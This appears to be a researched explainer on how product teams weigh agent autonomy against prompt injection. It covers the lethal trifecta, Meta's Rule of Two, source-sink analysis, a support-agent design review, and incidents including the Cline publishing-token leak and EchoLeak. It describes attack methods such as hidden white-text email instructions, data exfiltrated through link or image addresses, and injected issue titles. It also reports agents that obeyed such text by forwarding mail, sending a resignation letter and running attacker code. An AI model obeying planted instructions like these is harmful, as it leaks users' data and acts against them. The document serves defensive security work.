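# How product teams trade off agent autonomy against prompt injection exposure in practice

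## What is prompt injection, and why is it considered unsolved?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a user's goal, often over many steps, by calling tools, which are functions that do things like open a web page, run a command or send an email. Companies now sell agents that operate a browser under the user's own logins, work through an inbox, or write and run code. Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party writes text that makes the model do something its user or developer did not ask for, and leaves that text where the model will read it.

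The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, before agents were common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, separates direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text sits in a web page, a document or a tool's output. Indirect injection is the main worry with agents because the user is the victim. Any material an outsider could have written counts as untrusted content, and a useful agent processes a great deal of it.

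The team building an agent decides which tools it gets, which data it can open, and how much autonomy it has, meaning how much it can do before a person must approve a step. These would be ordinary product decisions if models reliably ignored instructions from strangers, but nobody has yet built a model that does so every time.

### How an agent processes text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a harness. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and any attached documents into one long sequence, which the model continues. If the continuation is an answer, the harness shows it to the user. If it is a tool call, meaning a structured line that names a function and its arguments, the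 harness runs the function, appends the result to the sequence and has the model continue from there. This repeats until the model produces an answer, which can take dozens of calls.

After a few rounds, the sequence contains text from the developer, the user and strangers who wrote the pages the agent opened. Harnesses label the parts, and developers train models to prioritize the developer's and the user's instructions over anything in a retrieved document. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and training gives the model only a strong tendency to follow that priority. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly contrasts this with an operating system, where the processor keeps ordinary programs out of the memory that belongs to the system's core. A language model has no enforced boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

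Some agents also keep notes between sessions. If an injection gets into those notes, the harness will feed it back to the model on later tasks, possibly long after the original web page is gone.

### An inbox summary, step by step

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and a late-2025 post by Anthropic all illustrate the attack with much the same story about an email assistant.

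A user asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail. The assistant has tools for listing, opening, searching and sending messages. The model first calls the listing tool, and the harness runs the call and appends eight subject lines to the model's context. The model then opens each message. Seven are ordinary. The eighth looks like an enquiry from a supplier, but under the visible text the sender has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background. In it, the sender asks any assistant handling the mailbox to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before finishing its other work. The user would not notice this paragraph, but the harness passes it to the model with the rest of the email.

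A recent model will usually carry on summarising, perhaps noting that one message looked suspicious, but occasionally it will search for the word "confidential" instead. The harness runs the search and adds the private messages to the model's context. The model then generates a call to send them to the stranger's address. Since the user has allowed the assistant to send mail, the harness runs this call too, and the mail server receives an authenticated request from the user's account. Finally, the model writes the summary, which may be perfectly good. Private data has gone to someone who should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration, even though nobody stole a password and no program malfunctioned.

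OpenAI has demonstrated a working attack of this type against its own product. It trained a language model to search for injections that would work against the agent in its Atlas browser, and let the model test each attempt in a simulator before committing to it. One email the model wrote asked the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI then retrained the agent, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated version detects this email and asks the user what to do.

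Some attacks are more sophisticated than hidden white text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a short to-do list, and claims in passing that the recipient's AI assistant has full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails. OpenAI reports that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss messages like this one. To catch it, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without any information about the company or the meeting.

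### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older fault called SQL injection. SQL is the command language of most databases. If a website builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database interprets the command before it uses the value, so it treats the value as a string of characters to store or compare, even if it contains SQL. This solves the problem because it also protects against inputs no one has thought of yet.

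In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C had noticed that experienced web security people tend to assume the two problems are alike, and argues against expecting prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. In the essay's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it. A database distinguishes the commands it executes from the values it holds, but in a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer some passages over others, mark the untrusted passages, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder without ruling them out, because they try to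 impose a distinction that the technology does not have. Blocking known phrases is the weakest option, since an attacker can always find another wording.

David C prefers to class prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a high-privilege program into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. For design purposes, the worst case is that an attacker can use the agent's tools directly. If the system's owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor place for a language model.

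This argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that a fix is impossible. David C says there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come. The argument also concerns only the model, and a developer can put a boundary in the software around it. The Frontier Model Forum cites one such design, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where every piece of data came from, so its guarantees do not depend on the model noticing an attack. Such designs restrict what an agent can do, which causes most of the difficulty for product teams.

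Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and websites became safe only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies build language models into most of their applications. Prompt injection also has no equivalent of parameterised queries, which web developers in 2010 could adopt to prevent SQL injection.

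### Who calls the problem unsolved

The companies that build agents describe prompt injection as unsolved. In October 2025 Meta called it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). That month OpenAI launched Atlas, and the company's head of security called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. In December, Parker (2025) of Google's Chrome team called it an "open challenge" and the primary new threat to all agentic browsers in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, and conceded that the model that plans the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it takes in web content. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it expected to work on the problem for years. Anthropic called it "far from a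 solved problem".

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were each launching or extending a browser agent at the time, so these admissions ran against their commercial interest and deserve some weight. But a vendor can also point to them when something goes wrong. The Decoder made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering. The outlet objected that scams exploit human inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the models' architecture, which is the vendor's job to fix.

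The objection seems right about responsibility, since a user cannot retrain a model and most users will never see the text that misled it. But OpenAI's comparison covers a problem that the SQL comparison misses. Even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, false claims in an email about who had approved what could still deceive an agent that has to act on emails. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI also reaches a conclusion close to the NCSC's, that the system should be built so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage.

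Statements from 2026 are not much softer. In May, the cyber agencies of five countries said in joint guidance that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models at their core, and advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*). In June, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, told a London conference that prompt injection was an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, the NCSC warned against relying solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). On December 2, Mick McNeil, the head of an AI vendor, told Constantin (2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents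 fail*) that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

The best evidence against calling prompt injection unsolved comes from tests of the newest models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on that Anthropic model in 129 browser scenarios, though 2 percent succeeded within 15 attempts on a broader test. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported no successful attacks on three recent models in the company's original test. These are large improvements, but they show resistance only to particular sets of attacks, which is weaker than the protection a parameterised query provides.

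### Useful access and borrowed access

In the inbox example, the attacker used only access and tools that the user wanted the assistant to have. The assistant needed to read mail from strangers because much of the mail worth summarising comes from them, and it needed the old messages for context and the sending tool for replies. An injected agent acts with the permissions its user granted, so every permission that makes it more helpful also increases what an attacker can do. OpenAI makes the same point about Atlas, saying that the generality that makes a browser agent useful also broadens the risk, since the agent can forward an email, send money or delete files much as its user can.

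Teams measure an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Chrome's engineers compute it after changes to their agent to see whether a defence has got worse. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, especially how many tries the attacker gets. Anthropic wrote in late 2025 that a rate of 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk". Even a rate that low matters because attackers can try many times, since emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent.

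A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service desk where the payment system caps the refunds any customer can receive, however persuasive the customer is. O'Reilly's example is a purchasing agent whose proposed payments go through a fixed check. The check allows at most $50,000 per invoice and only approved suppliers, and it sends anything above $10,000 to a person. It would block an injected agent's attempt to pay $1.2 million, whatever the reason for the attempt, but it would let through a fraudulent $9,000 invoice from an approved supplier. Fogel warned that in some attacks a list of pre-approved commands had made the attacker's work easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on it.

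Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. The NCSC's May 2026 advice, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, adds that the system should have that access for the shortest time required. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the counter-example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. That is easy to fix, but the email assistant is harder. David C recommends a simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. A random sender has no right to search the user's mailbox or send mail from it, so the assistant could do neither while reading that sender's message. It could summarise the message but not look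 up the earlier correspondence and answer it, which is a large part of what people want an email assistant for.

The principle is even harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because nobody knows in advance what the task will be. In one session a coding agent may summarise a file, write a program, run it and query company data. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when a step requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards, but concedes that this fits badly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. Vendors also leave part of the problem to users. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises people to give an agent access only to the data a task needs, and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

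## Which combinations of access make an injected agent dangerous?

Least privilege limits how much access an agent gets, but it doesn't cover which permissions are dangerous together. A tool that reads strangers' emails and a tool that sends mail can each do little harm alone. Three design rules published in 2025 and 2026 address such combinations.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. In the inbox attack, the stranger's email contained the instructions, the mailbox contained data worth stealing, and the agent used the sending tool to send that data out. Removing any one of these three elements prevents the theft.

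Teams can easily overlook the outbound channel, because almost any web request can serve as one. An injected agent can put stolen text into the address of a page or image on the attacker's server, and the attacker then reads it in the server's log. Sometimes one product supplies all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read issues that anyone can file on a public project, open private code, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had found.

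Willison thinks the only reliable protection against this kind of theft is to remove one of the three properties. In later notes, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison (2026) adds that the outbound channel is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. That seems right for most assistants, because they need private data to do personal work and untrusted content to read email or the web.

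Dangerous combinations can also arise unintentionally, because users install tools one at a time. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, and lists ten combinations of capabilities that should not occur together. Its version of the trifecta is credential access, file reading and outbound network access. One package might provide the first two and another the third, so a team has to review all the installed packages together. This version leaves out untrusted content, because scanning the packages' capabilities does not reveal what text the agent will later read. A team can therefore automate part of the check, but it still has to work out who can write to each place the agent reads from.

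### The Agents Rule of Two

Besides stealing data, an injected agent might delete files or send a resignation letter. Meta's October 2025 rule covers these actions too, and Willison (2025) welcomed it for that reason in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta modelled the rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Since 2019, Chromium's developers have followed a guideline that a piece of code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*).

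Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has access to the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. Human approval is less effective when the person doesn't review the actions carefully.

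The full version of Meta's email assistant has all three properties. Meta describes three reduced versions, and the user gives up something different in each.

The [BC] version keeps the mailbox and the sending tool but processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The attacker's message never reaches the model, but mail from new customers, job applicants and couriers doesn't either, so the user has to go through that mail alone. The protection also depends on knowing who sent a message, and a friend's hijacked account would still count as trusted.

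The [AC] version can read messages from anyone and send mail, but has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment, where an injection would do no serious harm. However, an email assistant without access to the user's email would have little use as a product.

The [AB] version can read and search everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Of the three versions, it is the most plausible one for people to want to use, and its main drawback is that it can't reply to new contacts unattended. Private data can still reach the wrong person among the trusted recipients. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes cases in which an agent passes sensitive data to a teammate who should not have it, even though every tool call fits the user's request.

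In notes on Meta's post, the security researcher Michael Bargury called one difficulty with the email example "the BIG problem". Spam is untrusted data and personal mail is private data, but both arrive in the same inbox. The [BC] version depends on a program telling them apart, and it is unclear how it should do so.

Meta gives three more hypothetical examples. A travel assistant [AB] searches the web and holds the customer's private details. A person confirms each reservation or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed itself. A research assistant [AC] fills in forms and sends requests to any site, using a sandboxed browser without the user's logins. A coding agent [BC] changes production systems. Meta would filter everything this agent reads by author, and people would review material that the filter wrongly blocked.

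Bargury liked the restriction on web addresses and the browser without logins, but thought the author filter sounded "very difficult" because most commits (recorded code changes) are unsigned. He also noticed that Meta often restricts what can go into a tool instead of removing it. The travel assistant can still book and pay, so it has [C] under supervision. The rule is therefore looser than the phrase "choose two" implies, and much depends on how well the team restricts the third property.

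#### Changing configuration partway through

An agent can sometimes move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts in [AC], browsing the internet, and loses its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. Its context then contains both strangers' text and private data, but an injection cannot send the data out. Communication has to stay off for the rest of the session, because turning it back on would complete the chain from [A] through [B] to [C].

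A coding agent could use this to read a library's documentation online and then inspect private code offline, but it could not download a missing package afterwards. Meta mentions only communication in this example, but [C] also includes changing state, so the agent's access to internal systems would presumably also have to be read-only.

An agent's memory can carry an injection between sessions that each satisfy the rule. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page in an [AC] session and saves a note containing the attacker's text. If a later [BC] session loads that note, the text reaches an agent with private data and the power to act. Bargury asked whether [C] covers an agent's own internal state. He guessed that it does not, but thought it would have to for agents that keep a persistent scratch pad. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, recommends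 logging memory writes as security events.

### Sources, sinks and the customer-service desk

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, an older method from security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For agents, OpenAI says this often means untrusted content combined with an action such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

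In practice, a team lists every source and every sink, traces the paths between them, and puts a limit somewhere on each path. This is finer-grained than the Rule of Two, which classifies the agent as a whole. For example, opening a link is dangerous if the model can write private data into the address but harmless if the address is fixed, so the team can restrict the address without changing the rest of the agent. OpenAI aims to prevent dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data from happening silently. But this approach has no simple pass mark like "no more than two", and a team that misses a path may not find out until someone exploits it.

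OpenAI recommends setting an agent's limits by asking what controls a human in a similar job should have, and then implementing those for the agent. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker, who acts for an employer but spends the day hearing from people who may be lying. One customer might say a refund never arrived, and another might threaten harm unless the company pays. The employer sets rules, caps refunds and has software flag likely phishing emails, but still expects that somebody will fool the worker.

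This is practical advice, because most companies have already set refund limits and approval levels for their staff. The comparison between agents and employees is weaker on deterrence. OpenAI separately hopes that people will come to trust its agent like a colleague. Commenting on that hope, Willison wrote that a friend who abused access to his browser would face social consequences, but an AI system cannot be held accountable. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it in thousands of chats with the same model, whereas the same wording may not work on every human clerk. A limit that is tight enough for one employee may therefore be too loose for the agent. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

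### Objections to the rules

Two days after Meta published the Rule of Two, Willison added an objection to his favourable review. Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state. Willison pointed out that an agent with those two properties can do harm without access to any private data, and that adding an exception would make the rule less simple.

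Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that do not matter for its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but how it applies now depends heavily on what a team calls sensitive. Meta's research assistant can submit forms to any website, so an attacker might use it to post spam. This would hurt other people more than the user, and Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule is not meant to stop.

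All three rules also concern what an agent can reach, but an attacker can do harm by changing what the agent concludes. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* distinguishes this manipulation of judgement from cases where a model mistakes data for a command. An agent has to read material to make decisions, so self-praise inserted in a research paper might improve the agent's assessment of the paper without containing any instructions. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's answer because it considers the consequences less serious. That is reasonable for an email summary, but a biased answer may be the main danger when an agent shortlists suppliers or job candidates.

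The most serious commercial objection is that customers want products with all three properties. Meta concedes that some "highly sought-after use cases" will not fit the rule, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other models could give the approval instead. McKerchar calls the trifecta "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says pilot programmes have failed because teams constrained their agents so much that the agents became ineffective.

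OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a popular example. According to Willison, it had over 114,000 GitHub stars when it was two months old. *ASTELD* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that OpenClaw combines private data, untrusted content and external action by design, and that the model and its powerful tools share a security domain. McKerchar notes that OpenClaw offers a sandbox for tool calls, but users have to turn it on.

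More recently, better models have called Meta's rule into question. Meta intended the rule to apply only until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, and in August 2026 Anthropic published results suggesting that its coding agent might be close. An outside tester, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 attacks across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent models running in a mode where a classifier checks proposed actions. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

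Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He thought such a check would struggle with an attack in which a package's setup instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach, but the command looks like ordinary setup. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. This result could justify relaxing the rules where mistakes would do little harm, but it seems too early to drop them for an agent that holds production credentials or customer records.

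### A team that applied the rule

The security team at Databricks, a data-platform company, applied the Rule of Two to Social Gauge, an agent that reads social media and news and combines them with a business's customer records. In the team's attack scenario, the agent reads a social media post containing an injection, retrieves financial data it never needed, and either sends the data out or alters internal tables to influence later decisions.

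The team agreed that removing one property is the most effective protection, but found that most agents need some degree of all three, so it kept them all and described nine controls to restrict each one. For private data, the agent queries the database with the permissions of the person asking, so an attacker who hijacks it gets only that person's access. For outbound communication, an administrator can block every connection except to listed destinations. For untrusted inputs, the team put filter models in front of a Llama 4 model and tested them with a few hundred stock attack prompts. The filters cut the attacks' success rate by more than 90 percent in each of three categories, but an attacker who kept revising the prompts would probably do better.

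Databricks used Meta's rule to organise its review but departed from it, because none of the nine controls is the human approval that Meta asks for when an agent has all three properties. Databricks also sells the platform that provides the controls, and its experiment tested only the filters, so it does not show how much all the controls together would reduce harm. Other companies use the trifecta in a similar way. In *Move Fast, Stay Secure*, a conference session from Databricks, Karol Piekarski of the credit-data company Experian and Nishith Sinha of Databricks present the trifecta as the class of risk that their agent security framework addresses.

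### A design review for a support agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that answers customers by chat, looks up orders and settles small complaints. McKerchar advises security teams to begin by listing every tool an agent has and every credential it can reach. The table lists these for the shop's agent and suggests a limit for each.

| Input or tool | Source | Sink | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
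| Customer's messages and attachments | Yes | No | None that keeps the product useful |
| Shop's help pages | Only if outsiders can edit or comment | No | Exclude comments |
| Order lookup | Yes, through gift messages and delivery notes | No, but it supplies private data | Software takes the customer's identity from the login |
| Courier's tracking page | Yes | Yes, if the model writes the address | Software builds the address from the order record |
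| Reply shown on screen | No | Yes | No images from outside the shop |
| Emailed transcript | No | Yes | Send only to the verified address on file |
| Refund | No | Yes | Cap per customer and per day, paid to the original card |
| Change of account email | No | Yes | Remove from the agent |
| Notes on the customer's file | Yes, in later sessions | Yes | Staff approve notes before the agent can reuse them |

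The shop cannot remove [A] because its users are outsiders. An attacker can type instructions into the chat or hide them in a gift message. The review therefore has to concentrate on private data and sinks.

The order lookup is the main risk to private data. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes a demonstration in which an attacker hijacked an example customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and extracted the company's whole customer database. Microsoft has since blocked that injection. If the shop's software takes the customer's identity from the login and the model cannot change it, the same attack exposes only the logged-in customer's orders.

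Attackers can use the transcript tool, which is meant to send people a copy of their own conversation, for phishing. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti got chatbots to email other people from a company's support mailbox by forging a sender's address and typing a simple instruction. He earned over $50,000 in bug bounties from his tests of support chatbots. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* also covers ways around multi-factor authentication. The shop should send transcripts only to the address on file and should not accept an email's "from" line as proof of identity.

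Changing the account's email address is worse, because whoever controls the address can usually reset the password. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to change the address. Meta's Andy Stone said the issue had been resolved (Krebs on Security, 2026). The attackers did not need the assistant to reveal any private data, so a team checking only for the trifecta might have approved this tool. Under the Rule of Two, the accounts are a sensitive system and changing the address is a change of state. Removing the tool would make it harder to help people who have lost access to their email, who are among those who most need help. Recovering a valuable Instagram account can take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security.

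An agent's reply can leak data even when it goes only to the shop's own staff. Researchers at Noma Security submitted a malicious entry through the sales-enquiry form of a Salesforce product. When an employee asked the AI agent about the enquiry, the agent's answer included an image whose address contained the email addresses of other sales leads. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but the researchers had bought one that had expired. The shop should keep its own list short and check that it still owns each domain.

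For the remaining tools, WordPress's *Defensive Data Design* (2026) offers a useful rule of thumb, which is to make drafting and moving things to the trash easy, and publishing and deleting hard. The shop's agent could propose any refund but pay only small ones, leaving the rest as drafts for staff. A cap of $40 per customer would still let an attacker with 500 accounts collect $20,000, so the table also includes a daily limit. Within those limits, a customer who lies convincingly about a missing parcel will sometimes get $40, as they would from a human clerk.

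## What harm has prompt injection done in deployed products?

Most of the evidence about prompt injection in real products comes from researchers who found weaknesses and demonstrated them, usually on their own accounts or test copies. People are also increasingly planting instructions on live websites and in files, hoping that an agent will obey them. Confirmed damage from prompt injection is rare. The best-documented case is the February 2026 attack on the coding tool Cline, which put an unwanted program on the machines of people who installed an official release.

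### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers had announced 5 million installs by early 2026. Developers run it as a code editor extension or as a command-line program downloaded from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added another agent to the project's GitHub repository to sort incoming issues. When someone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine on which Anthropic's Claude read the issue, looked through the code and wrote a first response.

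Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger this agent and that the model had a tool for running shell commands. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, lists its other tools, including ones for writing and editing files and fetching web pages. The harness also pasted each issue's title directly into the model's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that got the model to run their code. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. His text looked like a routine setup instruction, the type of attack Willison expected a classifier to struggle with.

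#### How the publishing token leaked

The issue sorter had access to little worth stealing. Cline had restricted the sorter's GitHub access to reading the repository, which was public, and writing to issues. According to Khan, the only secret it could reach directly was the key for using Claude.

However, the issue sorter shared a cache with the job that builds and publishes Cline's nightly test version. A cache stores files to speed up later jobs, and GitHub makes it available to every job in a repository, including jobs that don't explicitly use it. An attacker who controlled the issue sorter could tamper with files that the nightly job would later load, and so run code in a job that held Cline's publishing credentials. These credentials could also publish official releases, because the two editor marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than a single product, and Cline used one npm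 package for both versions.

Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The maintainers then checked their organisation's npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

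The attack started before Khan's article was published, although these dates suggest that the attacker learned of the flaw from it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), Michael Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. It showed that an unknown user had attacked the real issue sorter on 28 January, 12 days before the article, with text copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the repository. Cline had had his report for almost four weeks when the attack started, so a quick reply would probably have prevented it.

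The evidence that the token leaked through the issue sorter is strong but partly circumstantial. Cline describes the route by which an attacker could have reached the token, and Bargury is highly confident that the unknown user took it, although he could not recover the code the attacker ran. Khan had seen suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and called the issue sorter "the most obvious path", but was not sure.

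#### Which permissions mattered

Closing the issue sorter to strangers would have defeated its purpose, since strangers write many of Cline's bug reports. Cline's other choices would have been easy to change. Khan recommends letting such an agent read files and make only the necessary GitHub calls, with no general shell and no ability to write or edit files. An agent that sorts bug reports would lose little from this. He also recommends that publishing jobs not use caches, which adds a few minutes to build time, and that nightly versions have their own package name and credentials.

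Meta's Rule of Two might not have flagged the problem. The issue sorter read untrusted content and could change state, but its listed permissions gave it almost no access to anything sensitive, so a reviewer could reasonably have classed it as [AC]. The sensitive access came from the shared cache, which those permissions did not include. To find it, a team would have had to check which other systems used anything the agent's machine could write to.

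Human approval didn't help either. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but that rule covered Cline's own release process. Anyone with the token could bypass that process and publish directly to npm.

Cline removed the issue sorter and a similar job that reviewed proposed code changes, and it stopped using caches in its publishing jobs. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it also switched its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, which lets a release job prove its identity to npm each time instead of relying on a long-lived token. This leaves no such token to steal, but a tampered release job could presumably still publish a bad version, so the change to the caches matters too. Cline has told Khan that it is working on a safer design for any future agent of this kind, but in the meantime its maintainers have lost the automation.

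#### How much damage it did

The attacker added one line to the package that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and the editor extensions were unaffected. Cline published a corrected version after about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites a count by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version in that time, by people and automated systems. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an estimate of around 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the bad version seems to have been downloaded at about the usual rate.

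Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked, and it calls the added program benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That description is generous, since OpenClaw has all three parts of the trifecta and these users had not asked for it. Bargury also objected to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. However, he thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had recently probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

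So the damage was small because of what the attacker chose to install. Khan points out that a coding tool often has access to its user's credentials and source code, and that many users update automatically. Someone else with the same token could have published a program that stole passwords, and none of Cline's controls would have stopped it during those eight hours.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

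The best-known case involving an office assistant is EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and other data in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security, the security company that named the attack, told Microsoft about it in January 2025, according to Windows Central.

The EchoLeak attack began with an email to an employee. It was worded as if addressed to a person, which got it past Microsoft's injection filter, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*. When the employee later asked Copilot a business question, Copilot retrieved the email along with relevant internal material and followed the sender's instructions to put some of that material into the address of a link or an image. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, recognised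 the lethal trifecta in the attack and said the same type of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. Researchers demonstrated a related attack on ChatGPT's email access the same year.

Copilot already followed one form of least privilege. According to Heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, it can retrieve only what the employee asking the question is allowed to see. This stops a curious colleague from using Copilot to read the payroll, but it does much less against an outsider who uses an employee's access, especially if that employee works in finance or runs the company. Windows Central also reported that Copilot's default configuration exposed users to the attack.

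SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June that rated it critical. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and no customers were affected.

This is Microsoft's own finding. There is no particular reason to doubt it, and the company is best placed to know because it runs the service, but outsiders have little means of checking. Customers also spent about four months using an assistant with a critical flaw they hadn't heard of. Security researchers normally keep quiet until a fix is ready, because an announcement would help attackers. As a result, a company deciding how much data to give an assistant cannot take the newest flaws into account.

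### How common are planted instructions on the web?

Two studies published in April 2026 searched Common Crawl for text aimed at AI systems. Common Crawl is an archive of the public web that publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month.

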